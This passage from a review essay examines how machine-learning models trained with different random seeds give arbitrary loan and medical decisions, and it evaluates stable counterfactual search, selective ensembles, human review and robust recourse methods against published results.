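The table shows results for new seeds, with SNS starting from the minimum-$\ell_2$ counterfactuals. Costs are average $\ell_2$ distances, which are comparable only within a row because the data sets use different scales.

| Data set | Invalidation, minimum $\ell_2$ | Invalidation, with SNS | Invalidation, autoencoder | Cost, minimum $\ell_2$ | Cost, with SNS | Cost, autoencoder |
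|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 6% | 35% | 4.49 | 6.23 | 7.15 |
| Seizure | 77% | 13% | 11% | 8.23 | 9.60 | 13.66 |
| CTG | 49% | 0% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Warfarin dose | 30% | 0% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 2.62 |
| HELOC | 61% | 0% | 15% | 0.11 | 1.71 | 1.35 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 4% | 20% | 2.65 | 4.68 | 4.24 |

SNS greatly reduced invalidation, whichever method produced the starting counterfactual. Projected gradient descent on the seizure data had the highest initial rate, with the average counterfactual failing on 94% of retrained networks. SNS reduced this to 16%. If retraining were equally likely to move the boundary either way, only about half of the points just past it should fail, so a rate of 94% suggests that the search was exploiting quirks of the base network. Black and colleagues note that finding a counterfactual is mathematically the same problem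 as finding an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to fool a network. Researchers first used projected gradient descent to find adversarial examples.

Leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training example, invalidated fewer SNS counterfactuals. The invalidation rate was at most 4% on the seizure data, at most 1% on the warfarin records and zero on the other four data sets. Without SNS, minimum-$\ell_2$ counterfactuals failed on between 27% and 64% of the retrained networks.

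The autoencoder method beat the best version of SNS in only one comparison, the seizure data with new seeds, at 11% against 13%. The standard deviations were 17 and 8 percentage points, so this difference means little.

The comparison has a more general weakness, because each method's average covers only the inputs for which it found a counterfactual. The autoencoder method succeeded for 38% of inputs on German Credit and 14% on Taiwanese credit, while the minimum-$\ell_2$ search succeeded for 84% and 100%. The averages can therefore cover quite different groups of people. Comparing SNS with its own starting counterfactuals is more informative, because SNS moves points that the first search has already found.

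The paper also leaves out an obvious competitor, the method Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) had designed in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* to produce advice that stays valid when new data changes the model. Later attempts include *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025).

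### The price of lasting advice

SNS does not try to keep the recommended change small, although the radius limits it. On HELOC, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the original input to the counterfactual rose from 0.11 to 1.71, which is more than the autoencoder method's 1.35. The sum of the changes rose from 0.43 to 7.18. Black and colleagues scaled these features to run from 0 to 1, so the new total is about the same as moving seven features across their whole range. An applicant might reasonably prefer a smaller change that may fail after retraining to a more reliable one that she can't make.

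The search radius accounts for much of this added distance. The researchers set it to 0.8 times the largest radius allowed for projected gradient descent, or 1.68 on HELOC. The average distance to a counterfactual there rose by 1.60, so the search must have moved nearly as far as it could. The paper does not report how invalidation changes with a smaller radius, so it is unclear whether applicants could have had similar stability with smaller changes.

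The cost of SNS counterfactuals also depends on the starting point. On Taiwanese credit, starting from minimum-$\ell_1$ counterfactuals lowered the cost from 4.68 to 3.50, below the autoencoder method's 4.24, with the same 4% invalidation. With the lowest-cost starting point for each data set, SNS had a lower cost than the autoencoder method on all but HELOC.

The experiments did not test larger changes to the data or fine-tuning, although Theorem 2 concerns a form of fine-tuning. Results from Rawal and colleagues suggest that invalidation is hard to predict when the data change more. They trained networks on bail records from 1978 and again on records from 1980, and both versions were about 99% accurate. Of the counterfactuals requiring the smallest changes, 91% failed on the newer version of a small network, compared with only 0.13% for a larger network.

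Black and colleagues also did not test whether people can carry out the advice. The SNS formula allows changes to an applicant's age and fractional values for yes-or-no features. Black and colleagues do not consider causality either, so the method treats features as independent numbers. If an applicant takes a second job to raise her income, her working hours and childcare costs may change too, and the application she submits may not be the one SNS found to be stable.

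## How far do the two methods reduce arbitrary decisions and protect recourse?

When a selective ensemble abstains, a loan applicant avoids an answer that a model trained with another random seed might have reversed, but she still needs the loan. Whether she is better off depends on what was wrong with the arbitrary answer and on what happens to her application next.

### When does an arbitrary decision wrong someone?

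Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that multiplicity can leave institutions unable to justify individual decisions. A bank can't justify rejecting an applicant by pointing to its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have accepted her. They also see an opportunity for a bank to choose the fairest or most interpretable of several equally accurate models. They link predictive multiplicity to variance, the part of a model's error that comes from chance in training. Ensembles and abstention limit the effect of multiplicity on individuals, but the bank still needs a justifiable way to decide the cases on which an ensemble abstains.

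In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself unless special circumstances apply. An applicant whom one lender rejects for no good reason can still try another. Creel and Hellman worry more about many institutions using the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same quirk could then shut a person out almost everywhere. They consider adding randomness as one way to make decisions less uniform.

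Reducing arbitrary decisions and protecting recourse can conflict. Suppose 60% of possible networks would reject a loan applicant, and ten banks train on the same data. If each bank uses a single network with its own seed, all ten reject her with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. If each uses an ordinary ensemble of 1,000 networks, all ten will almost certainly reject her. A selective ensemble of twenty networks would reject her about 13% of the time and abstain about 87% of the time. But a selective ensemble of 1,000 would also reject her almost every time, because 60% is well above the majority it needs. Her outcome would no longer depend on the seed, but no bank would lend to her. Training more networks reduces abstention partly by turning a slight majority among networks into the same decision at every bank.

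If the banks' ensembles abstain on an applicant, her prospects depend on what each bank does next. A loan officer can give her a reason for the decision, which she can't get when the outcome depends on a random seed. But two officers may disagree about her, so the outcome may depend on which one reviews her application. If the bank uses a single network instead, the outcome depends on the seed again. If it treats an abstention as a rejection, it turns her down because its networks gave different predictions for her, and if every bank does this, she can't get a loan from any of them.

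Human review also takes time. At the abstention rate that Black and colleagues found on German Credit with twenty models, people would have to decide 1,650 of every 10,000 applications, and 230 at the rate for Taiwanese Credit. An applicant who needs a car loan to start a job next week may lose the job while she waits. The selective ensembles paper does not test any fallback for abstentions.

The case against arbitrariness is stronger in medicine. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) argues that arbitrariness matters even in a single decision because patients have rights, including to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment. A patient cannot meaningfully consent to a diagnosis whose rationale changes unpredictably between equally valid models.

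### How did abstention fare in later studies?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested abstention under a larger change than a new seed or one missing example. They trained many models on random resamples of the same data and measured each person's self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree about that person. If 60% of the models accept someone, for example, two of them agree $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. Their ensembles abstained when self-consistency was too low. Once they accounted for arbitrariness, predictions on most common fair-classification benchmarks were close to fair without any method designed to make them fairer.

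Lockfisch and colleagues studied the question on five sets of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each data set and each of four network designs, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. They trained another 500 networks to study the effect of network size, for a total of 1,500. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

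Their ensembles answered only when every constituent model agreed, a stricter rule than the 2022 binomial test. This usually made the answers more stable. With one design, two single networks agreed on 94.6% of retinal scans, while a second ten-model ensemble matched the first on 96.2% of the scans the first had answered. On breast ultrasounds, however, agreement was lower for ensembles (87.9%) than for single networks (90.0%). Two unanimous ensembles of ten almost never contradict each other, so the second ensemble must have abstained on nearly all of the remaining 12%. Retraining can therefore still leave a patient without an answer they would otherwise have received.

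Abstention also cannot catch errors that the networks share. On the X-rays, even the most accurate of the 50 networks of one design got 16.4% of the test labels wrong, yet two networks of that design agreed on 97.3% of predictions, so they must have shared most of their errors. A patient whose X-ray the networks all misread would get the same wrong answer after every retraining.

In some cases, greater accuracy reduced disagreement without any abstention. A larger version of one design raised average accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed. Lockfisch and colleagues say this qualifies Black, Raghavan and Barocas's argument that more complex models can increase multiplicity by increasing variance.

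### Sending uncertain cases to human review

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tried to catch wrong predictions as well as unstable ones. They average the probabilities that the constituent models give instead of counting votes. Their score for an input $x$ is

$$c(x)=\left|\bar f(x)-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left|f_k(x)-f_k(v_j)\right|$$

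Here $f_k(x)$ is model $k$'s probability for one of the two labels, $\bar f(x)$ is the average over $M$ models, and $v_1,\dots,v_S$ are slightly altered copies of the input. The first term is the ensemble's margin, the distance of its average probability from 0.5. The second is the average change in a model's probability when the input changes slightly. If the average probability is 0.85 and the average change is 0.10, the score is $0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25$. Inputs with a score below a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer.

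The researchers tested this on language models fine-tuned repeatedly with different random seeds. Copies of BERT classified whether two sentences had the same meaning, and copies of T0, a larger language model, classified bank clients and census records written out as text. For each task, the researchers trained 100 models and drew smaller ensembles from them. The table adds up the outcome categories they report.

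| Task | Models | Wrong and not reviewed | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (BERT) | 1 | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| Sentence pairs (BERT) | 10 | 2.9% | 30.6% |
| Bank clients (T0) | 1 | 10.2% | 23.6% |
| Bank clients (T0) | 10 | 8.2% | 26.2% |
| Adult, income (T0) | 1 | 8.6% | 24.9% |
| Adult, income (T0) | 10 | 6.6% | 28.2% |

Ensembles let fewer errors through, but the gain was much smaller for T0 than for BERT, and reviewers would have to check many cases, including 28.2% of those in the Adult data set. The 2022 selective ensembles of twenty small networks abstained on only 2.4% of that data set, though they were designed to flag only unstable predictions.

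Banerjee and colleagues assume that reviewers label every case correctly. On Adult, the ten-model ensemble was wrong about roughly 37% of the cases it sent to review, so reviewers with a lower error rate on those cases would still improve the overall results. But the study does not measure how often real reviewers err or disagree with each other, so it cannot show whether review is less arbitrary than the ensemble.

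Whether a case goes to review can also depend on which models are in the ensemble. The researchers compared each small ensemble with the full set of 100 models. On the bank data, ten-model ensembles matched the full set on both correctness and referral for 87.8% of clients, up from 75.6% for single models. Some of the remaining mismatch comes from the small ensembles' slightly lower threshold, but the result suggests that some clients would go to review with one ensemble and not with another.

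It is less clear that the second term of the score helps. The researchers ranked inputs by score and compared the ranking with how often pairs of the 100 models disagreed. With ten BERT models on the sentence pairs, the rank correlation was 0.893 for the full score and 0.884 for the margin alone. With ten T0 models, the full score reached 0.859 and the margin 0.858 on the bank data, and on Adult they reached 0.865 and 0.869. For T0, then, the margin alone tracked disagreement about as well as the full score. Neither this study nor the one on medical images compares its rule with the binomial test from 2022.

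### What do later methods add to Stable Neighbor Search?

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, build directly on the idea behind SNS that a counterfactual is more likely to last if the network is confident and changes slowly around it. SNS checks the network along a single line from the zero vector. Hamman and colleagues instead sample $k$ random points $x_i$ around the counterfactual $x$. The practical version of their score is

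$$\hat R(x,m)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(m(x_i)-|m(x)-m(x_i)|\right)$$

where $m$ is the network's probability for the desired outcome.

The difference matters in the earlier example where SNS could choose 1.9 over 1.5. Suppose the network's output is exactly 1 between 1 and 2 and 0 elsewhere, and the score uses five evenly spaced points from 0.3 below each candidate to 0.3 above it. The network accepts all five points around 1.5, giving a score of 1, but only three of the five around 1.9, giving a score of 0.2. The new score is therefore higher for 1.5, the safer choice.

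Hamman and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual with a high enough score stays valid with high probability. The proof uses a stricter version of the score, based on the local Lipschitz constant, and covers what they call naturally occurring model changes. The weights may change by any amount, but the new model's prediction at each point must on average equal the old one's, its output must not change too fast between nearby points, and its predictions must vary little on realistic data. This guarantee is broader in one way than the theorem behind SNS, which covers only small changes to the last layer.

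The first condition is questionable for random-seed retraining. The bank's current network is one result of a random seed, so its prediction for an applicant need not equal the average over all seeds. The 94% invalidation rate of one search on the seizure data is also hard to reconcile with the condition. The guarantee cannot cover deliberate changes to the model, because Hamman and colleagues show that for any counterfactual, someone can construct a very similar model that rejects it.

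### One action for several models

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, starts from a list of competing models instead of an assumption about how one model will change. The list can mix linear models and neural networks. The applicant has a budget $\delta$, the largest change she can make. Jabbari looks for the action that does best on whichever model treats it worst:

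$$x^*\in\operatorname*{argmin}_{x:\,c(x_0,x)\le\delta}\;\max_{i}\;\ell(h_i(x),1)$$

Here $x_0$ is her current application, $c$ is the cost of changing it, and $\ell(h_i(x),1)$ is a loss that falls as model $h_i$ becomes more likely to accept her.

The method, ORPM, treats this as a game between a player who proposes actions and an adversary who sets each model's weight. All models start with equal weight. The player finds the action with the lowest weighted loss within the effort limit. The adversary then multiplies each model's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is that model's loss and $\eta$ sets the step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

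Suppose the first proposed action has an approval probability of 0.7 under one of two models and 0.2 under the other. Their squared losses are 0.09 and 0.64. If $\eta=1$, the second model's weight rises from 50% to about 63%, so its loss counts more in choosing the next proposal. After many rounds, ORPM returns the average of the proposed actions. For decision trees, it returns the candidate with the best worst-case result.

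Jabbari proves that after $T$ rounds with $n$ models, the two players together could gain at most

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{T}}+\bar\epsilon$$

by changing their strategies. $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error in finding the best action each round. With 24 models, 200 rounds and $B=1$, the first term is still 0.25. In the experiments, however, success rates had usually stopped improving by then. For neural networks, Jabbari's search finds only locally best actions, so the theorem does not certify those results.

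The general theorem also concerns a random choice among the proposed actions, but an applicant can follow only one. Jabbari gives an example with two actions and two models, where each model accepts a different action. Each model has a 50% chance of accepting an action chosen at random, but neither action satisfies both models. The applicant may have no action that every model accepts, either because the models accept no application in common or because reaching one would require more change than the applicant can make.

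The experiments show how demanding this requirement can be. Jabbari measured the size of a change as straight-line distance after scaling each feature by its standard deviation, so a budget of 2 allows one feature to move by two standard deviations. The tests covered people whom at least half of the models rejected. The table gives success rates on German Credit with a budget of 2.

| Competing models | An action works for a given model (average) | Every model has some action that works | One action works for all | ORPM |
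|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 linear models | 92.5% | 64.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 12 decision trees | 99.5% | 94.5% | 53.4% | 53.4% |

For linear models, the main obstacle was that there was often at least one model a person could not satisfy within the budget. Requiring a single action that worked for every model lowered success by only another 7 points. For trees, almost everyone could satisfy each tree separately, but the actions conflicted, so requiring a single action lowered success by 41 points. With a larger budget of 5, ORPM succeeded for 99.7% of people with the linear models and 98.4% with the trees. On COMPAS, however, it succeeded for only 78.5% with five trees, even with a budget of 10.

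The requirement can also affect groups differently. Jabbari compared people under 40 with older people on Give Me Some Credit, a public set of credit records, using 12 trees and a budget of 1. Younger people succeeded less often, by an average of 6.7 percentage points for a single tree and by 29.5 points when one action had to satisfy all 12. With 24 trees, the gap was 33.5 points. A larger budget did not always narrow the gap. With linear models, raising the budget from 5 to 10 reduced the age gap on this data set from 36.7 to 19.6 points, while raising it from 1 to 2 on COMPAS widened the gap between men and women from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Many of these estimates are uncertain.

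An action that every listed model accepts may still fail on a new one. With 12 neural networks on German Credit and a budget of 3, ORPM found an action that all 12 accepted for 94% of people, but 50 further networks all accepted it for only 20%. The smallest change that satisfied all 12 also worked for 94% on the original networks, but there was nobody for whom all 50 new networks accepted it. As with a single network, stopping just past the decision boundary left the advice fragile.

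That 20% is not comparable with the 6% invalidation rate of SNS on German Credit. Jabbari counts an action as a failure if even one of the 50 networks rejects it, whereas the invalidation rate is an average over networks. If 80% of people face at least one rejection, the average invalidation rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 80%. Jabbari did not test SNS, so these experiments do not show which method would serve an applicant better at the same cost.
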